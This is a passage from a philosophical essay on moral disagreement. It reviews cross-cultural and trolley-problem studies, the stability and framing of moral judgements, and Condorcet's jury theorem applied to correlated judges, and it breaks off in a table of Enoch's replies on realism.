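In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that Hopi children in Arizona caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that Hopi adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic moral attitudes. His interviews recorded norms and considered opinions, not intuitions. Michele Moody-Adams later questioned whether an outsider could rule out every relevant difference of belief. The size of the moral difference is also unclear, since many white Americans of Brandt's time shot birds for sport.

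John Doris and Alexandra Plakias returned to the argument in 2008 with newer evidence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied why white people in the American South commit certain kinds of violence more often than those in the North. They attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. In one experiment, employers received a letter from a fictitious job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his honor. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than Northern ones, but there was no such difference when the applicant had stolen cars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen and Nisbett explained the culture by noting that many Southern settlers were descended from herders, who were less likely to lose cattle to thieves if they had a reputation for violent retaliation.

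Doris and Plakias tentatively conclude that ignorance of the facts does not explain this difference. The employers' letters are better evidence of a norm than of an intuition. Southerners may also believe that an unanswered insult invites worse treatment, which is a belief about the facts.

Doris and Plakias also cite a then unpublished experiment that recorded American and Chinese participants' verdicts on a case in which the authorities jail an innocent man to prevent a deadly ethnic riot. The Chinese participants were less likely to call the jailing wrong and more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible for it. This looks more like a disagreement about how much one man's rights weigh against other people's lives.

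### Trolley cases in many countries

In 2020, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reported what 70,000 visitors to a website said a man should do in three trolley cases. In Switch, he can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. The other two were the Loop Case, where the side track leads back to the five, and the footbridge case. On average across the countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in the Loop Case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case.

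The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. The countries are like thermometers that give the same order of warmth for three rooms but different temperatures for each. If each case has one right answer, these averages mean that at least 19 per cent of people were wrong about Switch, 28 per cent about the Loop Case and 49 per cent about the footbridge.

Philosophers usually report that most people reject pushing the man, so the 51 per cent is surprising. The visitors had chosen to take part, and of the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic details, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were younger than 32. Awad and colleagues also cite earlier research that found acceptance of such sacrifices has risen for decades, reaching about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. The share of people who reject pushing therefore seems to depend on who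 is asked and when.

Part of the variation between countries may have little to do with the merits of sacrificing one person for five. Sacrifice was more popular in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 in the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. If so, some people may reject the sacrifice, or even find it unthinkable, because of what their neighbours would think of them. A correlation across 23 countries cannot establish this, but such an influence would make an instrument unreliable.

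A 2022 study of 27,502 people in 45 countries by Bence Bago and colleagues found that people everywhere were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others. In Western countries, physical force mattered more if the death was a means of saving the others rather than a side effect. The evidence for this second pattern was inconclusive elsewhere.

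Other distinctions that seem basic to Western philosophers may be less widespread. In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser put similar dilemmas to rural Maya in Mexico, in Tseltal, their own language. Like people in large industrial societies, the villagers judged it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. But they did not judge it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Follow-up questions suggested that the villagers had understood the stories. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that small-scale farmers in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more, so this verdict is not limited to rich, educated societies.

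All of these trolley studies record verdicts about unfamiliar stories. People probably rely heavily on intuition to reach these verdicts, but a website visitor who chooses to push the man may still feel that pushing him is wrong.

### Accidents and intentions

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accident. They read short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. In the stories, someone hit a person, stole a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food. Some participants heard that he did it deliberately or had a motive, while others heard that it was an accident or that he had a reason not to do it. They then judged how bad the act was, how much he should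 be punished and what others would think of him.

Overall, intention multiplied the odds of a judgement one step harsher by about five. But it made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. It mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. All ten societies, however, judged a man who hit someone less harshly if he had acted in self-defence or needed to get past to put out a fire. None of them judged him less harshly for sincerely believing that it is good to hit weak people to toughen them up.

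Each society had about 32 participants, and only about eight of them heard the deliberate version of any one story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on a single story in one society. A later study, from 2019, found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than North Americans or Fijians of Indian descent. But when the experimenters first drew participants' attention to people's thoughts, the Yasawans' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. The Yasawans may judge accidents more harshly because they don't normally attend to intentions, rather than because they think intentions don't matter.

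Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, interpret the 2016 results more cautiously, noting that the effect of intention varied about as much between kinds of wrong as between societies. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, so they may blame a man who mistook poison for something harmless. They would then agree with people in Los Angeles that accidents excuse, but disagree about what counts as reasonable care.

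Barrett and Saxe also warn against inferring moral judgements from rules about liability. In a survey of old ethnographic records, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule that imposed the same penalty or compensation whether or not a harm was intentional. But a community can require a man to compensate his neighbour to restore peace, without thinking he did anything wrong. American courts also award some compensation for accidents, and reserve punitive damages for worse behaviour.

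Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that many people in Madagascar believe incest causes failed crops and deaths even if the couple did not know they were related, so the whole community has to repair the damage. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket, the same people distinguish clearly between accident and intent. Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand the distinction in the case of incest too, but are more troubled by the catastrophe they expect. The apparent difference in how they assign blame is largely a difference in belief about what incest causes.

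### Agreement on what counts

In 2019 Oliver Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for agreement about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Of 962 passages that evaluated one of these, 961 treated it as good. The exception came from the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where people admired those bold enough to steal openly.

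In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended this work to 256 societies, using a computer to count words connected with the seven behaviours. They again found most of the seven in most societies, in every region of the world. Counting words is a cruder measure of what a society approves of than reading the passages, but the results matched the earlier ones fairly well.

Both studies concern social norms as outsiders described them. They also covered only behaviours that Curry's theory had picked out in advance, so they could not show how much societies differ about sex, food or the treatment of animals. Most importantly, nearly every society may value loyalty to one's group and respect for property, while societies differ over who belongs to the group and whose property deserves respect. A slaveholding society could easily count as holding both values.

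Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, found that most people agree about which considerations count in trolley cases. In an earlier study, James Andow had asked about considerations such as whether the death of the man on the bridge counts against pushing him, and only about 72 per cent of people agreed that they count. Dabbagh suspected that many of the others had taken this as a question about whether to push. In two experiments, with 427 and 399 English speakers, he first asked some participants what the person in the story should do, and then whether each consideration counted when taken on its own. When asked this way, about 90 per cent in the first experiment and 87 per cent in the second agreed that the deaths counted against the act and the lives saved counted in its favour. In both experiments, roughly the same share correctly answered a separate question about which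 of three men was the shortest.

Dabbagh's clearer wording may also have prompted people to agree, because they read that the man's death was "a negative aspect" of pushing before they said whether they agreed. Still, probably few people think an innocent man's death is no reason against killing him.

People who agree about which considerations matter can still reach opposite verdicts if they weigh those considerations differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that each life saved is a reason to push the man and that killing him is a reason not to. Ann thinks killing him is as bad as letting eight people die, and Ben thinks it is as bad as letting three die. If there are two people on the track, both will refuse to push, and if there are ten, both will push. If there are four to seven, Ben will push and Ann will refuse.

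This helps an intuitionist like Ross, who claimed self-evidence only for what counts. But his secure intuitions do not settle whether to push the man. In many political disagreements, too, people seem to agree on what counts but not on what to do. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) measured which of two moral concerns people put first when they had to choose. As its title indicates, these choices helped predict political attitudes in a way that other measures did not.

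### One person's answers from week to week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people, mostly in Britain, what someone should do in six dilemmas. In each, the person could save several others, but one person would die as a result. Six to eight days later, they asked again, with new names for the characters. The 288 people who completed both rounds answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle.

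| Dilemma | Any change in rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 30% | 8% |
| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 56% | 20% |
| Divert a shark towards one swimmer | 55% | 16% |
| Kill a fellow hostage to free the rest | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 51% | 12% |

Between the first two rounds, an average of 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, and 46 per cent of people never crossed it on any dilemma. The correlation between people's ratings in the two rounds averaged 0.66, the same as Erik Helzer and colleagues found in a similar study in 2017. In a third round a week later, 12 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint.

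The changes would not be worrying if people had thought of good reasons for them, but this seems to have been rare. People who had crossed the midpoint once were much more likely to cross it again the next week, whereas a reasoned change of mind should last. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma made only about 19 per cent of the crossings. The study recorded only ratings, so some of the remaining changes may have come from careless answers to an online survey rather than from changing intuitions.

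Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if people have incompatible intuitions on different days for no good reason, the process that produces those intuitions cannot be reliable. This conclusion is too strong, because someone who contradicts herself on 14 per cent of questions could still be right 93 per cent of the time. As when two people disagree, at least one of each pair of conflicting answers must be wrong, so her average error rate must be at least 7 per cent, but it need not be higher. The study does show that a single answer about diverting the gas is weak evidence of a person's settled view.

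Comparing these figures with those from the trolley website suggests how much disagreement comes from unsteady judgement. If everyone's judgement were unsteady in the same way, two strangers would contradict each other no more often than one person contradicts herself. Given the average of 51 per cent, two random website visitors would disagree about the footbridge half the time, but only 10 per cent of people changed sides about it within a week. The samples and scales were different, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and people do seem to have different, fairly settled views of that case. By the same calculation, two visitors would disagree about Switch 31 per cent of the time, while 20 per cent of people changed sides about the gas, a very similar case. Much of the disagreement over such cases may therefore come from unsteady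 judgement.

More recent studies also find only moderate stability. *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (2025) gave people in Britain a questionnaire on practical wisdom twice, two months apart. The correlations for its ten parts ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. The lowest were for the parts about which features of a situation are morally relevant (0.45) and which are irrelevant (0.37). The questionnaire measured people's habits of moral thinking, not their verdicts on particular cases, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those for the dilemmas.

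Experience may also change people's standards. In *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* (2025), students rated twelve wrongs, such as tax fraud and cheating on a test, the day before and the day after a two-week visit abroad. Contact with other cultures made them less inclined to see such acts as unambiguously wrong. They may have learned something about morality or merely become more lenient, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

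### Wording and order

Sinnott-Armstrong relies partly on framing effects to argue that moral intuitions are unreliable. In 2016 Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated from published experiments that about 80 per cent of moral verdicts stay the same when the framing changes. Many of the reported effects are shifts such as from "very wrong" to "somewhat wrong", which do not make anyone's verdict false if the act is wrong. She concluded that framing effects do not show moral intuitions to be unreliable enough to support Sinnott-Armstrong's argument.

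Her estimate still implies that one verdict in five depends on the framing, which is a lot if someone's life is at stake. It may also be too low, because most experiments give each framing to a different group of people and so measure only the net change. In one part of Dabbagh's second experiment, which kept Andow's original wording, 91 per cent of people agreed that saving five lives counts in favour of diverting the trolley if they read that case first, but only 62 per cent agreed if they had just read about pushing the man. The order would therefore change the answers of at least 29 people in 100. The true number could be higher, because some people might change in the opposite direction and hide part of the effect.

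With the clearer wording, however, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent, so the order made almost no difference. Dabbagh concludes that intuitions about what counts are robust. Confusion about the question seems to have caused most of the order effect, and similar confusion may cause other framing effects.

In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which cases were presented influenced the judgments of 324 philosophers at least as much as those of other academics and the general public. But not every reported influence on moral judgment has been replicated. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged wrongs less harshly after thinking about cleanliness, but a 2014 replication with many more participants found no such effect.

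*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* compared moral verdicts in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. It found substantial evidence that people condemn an act less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approves of it. An authority's approval might sometimes change what is right, for instance by changing what people expect of each other, but it is hard to see how happening in another country could make an assault less wrong. A shared bias like this is a worse fault than unsteadiness, because averaging many people's verdicts would not remove it.

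### Ignorance of the facts

Many philosophers expect most moral disagreement to disappear once people agree on the facts. Richard Boyd thinks such agreement would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues. Aristotle, for example, defended some forms of slavery, and Ralph Wedgwood argues that this defence rested on the false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interest. If Wedgwood is right, modern critics of slavery need not worry about their disagreement with Aristotle, because they know that his belief was false.

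Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that this explanation rarely works. Some beliefs that seem factual are really moral. Racists have often called their victims less than human, which sounds like a mistake about biology. But the twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable doubted whether Jews were human while addressing Jews who he assumed could understand him. His complaint was that they denied the divinity of Christ. They did deny it, and his mistake was about what they deserved for it. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a fetus is a person usually already disagree about how we should treat it.

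Smyth also argues that people often find factual reasons after making up their minds. Someone who hates cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but would probably still want to exterminate them after learning that they do not. Many supporters of the death penalty likewise say that it deters murder, but Smyth cites research suggesting that a desire for retribution explains their support better. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that most moral judgements come from intuition. Smyth supposes, conservatively, that 75 per cent do. Both sides would then be relying on intuition in 56 per cent of disagreements, and mainly on factual beliefs in only about 6 per cent.

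These percentages are only an illustration. They assume that one person's way of forming a belief is independent of the other's, and they leave out the 38 per cent of disagreements in which just one side relies on intuition, where correcting the other side might end the dispute. But Smyth's main point is sound. Showing that a factual mistake explains a moral belief takes more than finding people who hold both. It requires some reason to think that they would give up the moral belief if they corrected the mistake, and philosophers who offer this explanation seldom provide one.

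A false belief can produce an intuition without being anyone's reason for it. If a community teaches its children for generations that some group is dangerous, the children may grow up to find it obvious that the group deserves harsh treatment, and still find it obvious after learning that the group is not dangerous. Correcting the false belief would not end their disagreement with people who lack the intuition, but the belief would explain the disagreement and give those people an independent reason to discount the intuition. Smyth would reply that they must then show that their own intuitions have a better history. A critic of slavery cannot show this just by saying that moral beliefs are prone to distortion, because hers are moral beliefs too.

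Nobody has measured how much moral disagreement is brute. A good test would have to give both sides the same information, check that they believed it, and ask them again later to exclude passing changes of mind. Studies of whole societies meet these conditions least well, and the poisoned well and the incest in Madagascar both show how easily an unnoticed belief about the facts can be mistaken for a different morality. The footbridge case comes closest, since the story gives everyone the same facts and most people keep the same view from week to week, though some may not believe that a man's body could stop a trolley.

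## Shared upbringing and the number of independent judgements

If a hundred displays around a building all show the reading from one sensor, a visitor who checks every display learns no more about the temperature than a visitor who checks one. The same may be true of a community in which nearly everyone finds a practice wrong. Its members may have thought about the practice separately and reached the same answer, or most of them may have learned the answer as children from the same few people. Their agreement looks the same either way, but it is much better evidence if they thought separately.

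### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a large group can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose the members vote on a yes-or-no question, each has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of 11 and 98 per cent in a group of 101. In the group of 101, about 61 members will be right on average, and chance will rarely reduce that number to 50 or fewer.

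If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. So the theorem cannot be used to answer someone who doubts that moral intuitions are better than chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes but does not make their errors independent. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who never speak to each other may all convict an innocent man. A common language, common assumptions or even a hot courtroom can also lead them to the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that independence fails in many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom, because everyone responds to the same evidence.

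We could try to restore independence by considering only the trials in which the witness lied. The jurors' remaining mistakes in those trials may be unrelated. But each juror is then probably worse than chance, so enlarging the jury makes a wrongful conviction more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension in the theorem. Holding more of the jurors' shared circumstances fixed makes it more plausible that their remaining errors are independent, but less plausible that they are always better than chance.

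### How many judges a crowd is worth

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose that *n* judges are equally reliable and that every pair has a correlation of *c*. The share of them who are right will vary from question to question. If their errors were independent, the variance of this share would be *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance for a single judge. With the correlation, it is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]/*n*. That is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent judges, namely

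*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*].

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten independent judges. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*c*, where *c* is the correlation, so at 0.1 no group can count as more than ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that sources of numerical estimates, such as thermometers, are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources when their errors are dependent.

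| Number of judges | Effective number if c = 0.01 | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two judges' errors would be hard to notice. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, both will be wrong on about 18 questions in 100, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

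The formula measures how much the share of right answers varies. It does not directly give the chance that the majority is right, which depends on where the shared errors come from. Suppose that on nine questions in ten, each member of a community has a 65 per cent chance of being right, but on the tenth their upbringing misleads them and the chance is 15 per cent. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.09. The majority in a group of 101 will be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if their errors were independent. A group of a million will do no better, because its majority will still be wrong on the questions where upbringing misleads its members.

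In this example, the community typically divides about 65 to 35 when the majority is right and 85 to 15 when it is wrong, so its largest majorities are the mistaken ones. Real communities may not be like this, since people may also agree overwhelmingly because the answer is obvious, but the size of a majority doesn't show why its members agree.

We can't directly measure the correlation between people's moral errors, because we would need to know which of their answers are wrong. But we can often find out how people came to hold their opinions, which gives us some idea of how many independent judgements those opinions represent.

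### Two villages

Suppose two villages disagree about whether it is wrong for a father to leave all his land to his eldest son. In the larger village, 950 of the 1,000 adults find it wrong. In the smaller one, 190 of the 200 adults find it permissible. Both villages know the same facts about farming and families.

Counting everyone, the vote is 960 to 240 that the practice is wrong. Among equally reliable and independent judges, only the margin matters, and here it is 720. List (2002) traces this result to Condorcet in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. If every villager is right 60 per cent of the time and the odds were even beforehand, the odds that the practice is wrong are now more than 10<sup>126</sup> to 1.

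But if the villagers were all equally reliable and had judged independently, most people in both villages would give the right answer. Chance could not plausibly produce 95 per cent majorities for opposite answers. Something within each village, such as what parents teach their children, must have shaped most of its members' opinions.

If errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each village and none between them, the larger village counts as 9.9 independent judges and the smaller as 9.6. If nearly all the villagers believe what their elders taught them, each village provides only one judgement, that of its tradition. An outsider with no reason to think either tradition more reliable should then be undecided, even though one village has four times as many people.

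Agreement between communities that have had little contact is therefore stronger evidence than agreement within one of them. Another thousand people from the larger village would add less than one-twentieth of an independent judge, while a thousand people from a third village with no connection to the others would add about ten. If each village counts as only one judgement, each tradition is right 80 per cent of the time, and the third village agrees with the first, the practice is 80 per cent likely to be wrong. Lack of contact today does not guarantee independence, because two remote villages may have inherited the same opinion from the same settlers.

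Judgements from a divided village can also be better evidence than judgements from a united one. If a thousand people thought about inheritance separately and split 600 to 400, the majority's view would be much stronger evidence than the agreement of 950 people who all learned the answer from the same elders.

### Growing up elsewhere

Someone from the larger village may realise that she would think the practice permissible if she had grown up in the smaller one. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought that this sort of fact should trouble people more than it does. He remarked that a man who is an Anglican because he grew up in London would have become a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

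The philosopher G. A. Cohen had the same worry about his own subject. He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on the meanings of words, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford also accepted it, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford over Harvard partly because going to Europe seemed more romantic, and that reason has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

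Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, calls this unease "contingency anxiety". He argues that an irrelevant cause is not enough to cast doubt on a belief. In one of his examples, Albert eats too much spaghetti, can't sleep, goes for a walk and discovers that the corner shop is open at 1 am. If he had eaten less, he would still believe that it closes at midnight, but this gives him no reason to doubt what he saw. Luck does not explain the worry either. Roger White points out that Cohen's problem would remain even if the United States had blacklisted him for his communist sympathies and he could never have gone to Harvard.

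Mogensen concludes that if contingency anxiety gives us reason to doubt a belief, the reason always comes from disagreement. Albert can ignore what he would have believed if he had stayed in bed, because he would have known less about the shop. But Cohen can't dismiss the Harvard philosophers as less informed than he is.

White thinks the cause of the disagreement then makes no difference. On this view, Cohen would have as much reason for doubt if just as many philosophers rejected the distinction but were spread randomly across both universities. Mogensen disagrees, because when we don't know why people reject a view, we can suppose that many of them were careless or misunderstood it. That explanation is less plausible once we know they reject it because of where they studied.

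But if Harvard's students mostly learned their opinion from a few teachers, a hundred of them may be no better evidence than those teachers alone. The same is true of Oxford's students, so his colleagues' agreement gives Cohen little extra support, and the disagreement is roughly one department's opinion against another's.

### Possible dissenters

Cohen thought that an imaginary opponent could be as troubling as a real one. He had grown up in a communist family and believed firmly in equality. He thought that discovering a twin brother whom a more moderate family had raised to tolerate some inequality would shake his confidence, and he saw no reason to be less troubled because he had no twin. White replies that someone could always disagree with us, whether or not we are right, so a merely possible opponent is not evidence of anything.

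Mogensen defends Cohen with a variation on Christensen's restaurant case. You calculate that each diner owes $43, and you correctly foresee that your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, are about to arrive at $45. Before they can, you use a ray gun to make them agree with you. You still have as much reason to doubt your answer as if they had disagreed. Similarly, detectives who know that Bob's fingerprints would be on the murder weapon if its handle could hold fingerprints have evidence as good as finding them there. Mogensen therefore thinks that disagreement that would have occurred counts as much as actual disagreement, provided that it was prevented only by something unrelated to who is right.

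The restaurant example is convincing because you know how all seventeen experts would have answered. Someone who wonders what she would have believed with a different upbringing usually knows much less. She can imagine a childhood that would have given her the opposite opinion, but she can also imagine many that would have given her the same one. If she considers only the first kind, she is like the psychologist in Killoren's example, who searches through thousands of watches for one that matches his guess. Possible dissenters should trouble her only if she has some idea how many possible communities would disagree with her, and some reason to think they would judge well.

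Not every possible dissenter can count. Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, imagines two experts who disagree and then find independent evidence that settles the matter. If every possible dissenter counted, they would also have to consider a third expert who might have rejected that evidence, then a fourth who might have rejected the answer to the third, and so on without end.

### Evidence of a bad influence

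Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks that disagreement is only one of several ways to discover that your beliefs may be unreliable. In her main example, you watch a short video as part of an experiment and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. You conclude from the data that they do. The experimenters then tell you that half of the participants saw a video with hidden images that biased their reading of the data. They will not say which half you were in.

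You should now be less confident, since there is about an even chance that the images biased you. If you replied that pets *do* help, so you must have been in the lucky half, you would be giving a version of the quick argument. The experimenter may keep her confidence because, although somebody could conceivably have biased her too, she has no evidence that anyone did. Here, much as with disagreement, Vavova holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

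When Cohen applied to universities, he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good. He later learned that at least one of them had misled most of its students about the distinction, and he had no reason independent of the dispute to think it was Harvard. Vavova thinks he should therefore lose confidence in his view. He could have kept his confidence if, for instance, he had known that an unusually charismatic professor had swayed Harvard's students but not Oxford's. A villager can likewise ask whether one of the two villages punishes people who question its customs, since she can find this out without deciding who should inherit land.

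Vavova thinks a bad influence on people's beliefs is worrying even if everyone agrees. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire population, the lack of dissent gives no one there a reason to trust their beliefs. She presents this as an objection to Mogensen, but his claim is narrower. It covers only cases where a different background would have produced a contrary belief, and he sets aside people who discover that they are brains in vats. He can therefore agree that the brainwashed citizens have a reason for doubt that does not come from disagreement.

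### Evolution and errors that everyone might share

All human communities have a common ancestry, so their moral errors may be correlated even if they have had no contact for thousands of years. If natural selection favoured certain moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, those beliefs could have spread whether or not they were true. Shafer-Landau describes an argument against moral realism based on this possibility. Defenders of the argument see no connection between how our moral beliefs evolved and moral truths that do not depend on us. They think we could have reached those truths only by luck, as someone might correctly guess the number of fish in the sea.

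Mogensen rejects the most prominent arguments of this kind, but thinks that evolution can undermine moral beliefs in another way. Whales have horizontal tails, while fish have vertical ones. Whales' tails are horizontal because whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, not because horizontal tails suit the places where whales live. Human moral intuitions may similarly reflect the kind of animal we happen to descend from. Charles Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Mogensen thinks that if this possibility gives us reason to doubt our intuitions, it does so because these imaginary people disagree with us.

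According to Klenk, Tomas Bogardus reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that if our species had evolved differently, we could easily have had moral beliefs that we now consider false, with evidence just as good as our actual evidence. Klenk accepts for the sake of argument that people should yield to their peers, including possible ones, but denies that evolution provides the right sort of disagreement. If human history had gone only slightly differently, people would still have believed that pain is usually bad and survival usually good, as people in all known societies seem to. If it had gone so differently that they rejected even these beliefs, they would not be our peers, because they would have different intuitions and so different evidence. Even if they were very good at physics, we would have no reason to think them as likely as us to be right about morality.

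This reply protects only the most basic moral beliefs. If our ancestors had been slightly different, we could still have ended up with different opinions about the footbridge case or abortion, and Klenk allows that some beliefs may be open to doubt for this reason. His argument about remote cases is also not very reassuring, because even if we have no reason to consider the bee-like people our peers, they could dismiss us in the same way, as Clarisse the sociopath could dismiss her critics.

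Even universal human agreement would not remove the doubt. With a correlation of 0.1 across the whole species, eight billion people's judgements would count as ten independent ones. If evolution would have made everyone think that parents should favour their own children whether or not this is true, their agreement is no evidence that it is true. Vavova adds that this worry does not depend on what other creatures would have believed. Evolution might have gone no further than slugs, which have no moral beliefs and so could not disagree with us, but that would not make our belief more trustworthy.

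However, the possibility that everyone is wrong is not a reason to think so. Vavova's principle requires independent evidence of a bad influence, and it is hard to see what this could be once we have set aside every moral belief, even the belief that pain is bad. A particular bias is easier to identify. For example, evolution would probably make people favour their relatives even if strangers mattered just as much, so we have some reason to be cautious about intuitions that favour relatives.

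### Which communities should count

A dissenting community's view should count for more if its members formed it independently, understand what they are judging and have nothing obvious to gain from the answer. An outsider can usually check these things without first deciding who is right, so the independence requirement allows her to consider them.

Slavery is a good test of these standards because so many communities accepted it, including some that had no contact with one another, such as the Romans and the Aztecs. If we judged only by the number of separate traditions that accepted it, slavery would seem to have a good deal of support.

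But communities with the same motive can make the same mistake without any contact. In both Rome and Mexico, the people powerful enough to enslave others profited from doing so. Their motive also helps with a difficulty in Killoren's argument, that many people accepted slavery without profiting from it. Most of these people grew up in communities whose richest and most influential members did profit, and if they learned their opinion from those members, their agreement added little evidence for it. None of this assumes that slavery was wrong.

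Enslaved people knew best what slavery was like, but they also had the strongest interest in ending it. Anyone who ignores every interested party has to ignore the enslaved as well as their masters. It seems better to separate enslaved people's verdict on slavery from their testimony about living under it. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, published an account of his life in 1789, and British readers with no stake in slavery could learn from it what slavery was like when they judged it.

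The most informative opinions may be those that go against both a person's upbringing and her interests. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a South Carolina slaveholder, became prominent abolitionists. Their judgements were not wholly independent, since both joined the Quakers, who had opposed slavery for decades. But it is harder to attribute their opposition to slavery to their childhood than it is to attribute their neighbours' support for it to upbringing.

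The same standards apply to today's opponents of slavery. Billions of people now condemn it, but that opinion spread around the world in about two centuries, partly through British treaties and naval power, so the number of independent judgements is far smaller. Most of these people would also lose nothing if slavery stayed illegal, so they are more impartial than slaveholders but give up little by opposing it. If a community had formed its view independently, knew what slavery was like and had nothing to gain from it, yet still found it permissible, that would be real evidence against the opponents' view. No clear example comes to mind, although a community that neither had slaves nor wanted any would seldom have had reason to consider the question.

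## Whether moral judgements measure one common thing

Counting independent judgements helps only if they are about the same question, just as two thermometers conflict only if they measure the temperature of the same place. The arguments from disagreement mostly assume that people with conflicting moral intuitions are like two thermometers on the same wall. Whether this is true depends on whether moral judgements are about anything and, if so, what they are about.

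Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, asks what each judge is trying to get right. Arith and Metic are both trying to multiply 936 by 724, so if they get different answers, at least one of them has failed. Gus and Tibus are both hungry, and each wants to know whether a vending machine contains anything tasty, which presumably means something that suits his own taste. If Gus decides that it does and Tibus decides that it doesn't, both may have succeeded. Two people who disagree about the footbridge case might be trying to answer the same question, like Arith and Metic, or different questions, like Gus and Tibus.

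### If there is one set of moral facts

According to moral realists, people who make moral judgements are like Arith and Metic. Either it is wrong to push the man or it isn't, no matter who is judging, so if Ann and Ben disagree, one of them is mistaken. The earlier arithmetic about error rates then applies.

Many people think that disagreement counts against realism itself. Enoch examines ten ways of arguing for this.

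| Why disagreement might count against realism | Enoch's reply |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to call other cultures mistaken. | That may be a reason not to say it, but it is not evidence that they are right. |
| The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, so there is no truth about it. | The Greeks may simply have been wrong. |
| Moral truths would be self-evident, so nobody who understood them could deny them. | Realists need not think that moral truths are self-evident in this sense. |
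| The best explanation of disagreement is that moral opinions reflect ways of life. | Self-interest and poor reasoning may explain it at least as well. |
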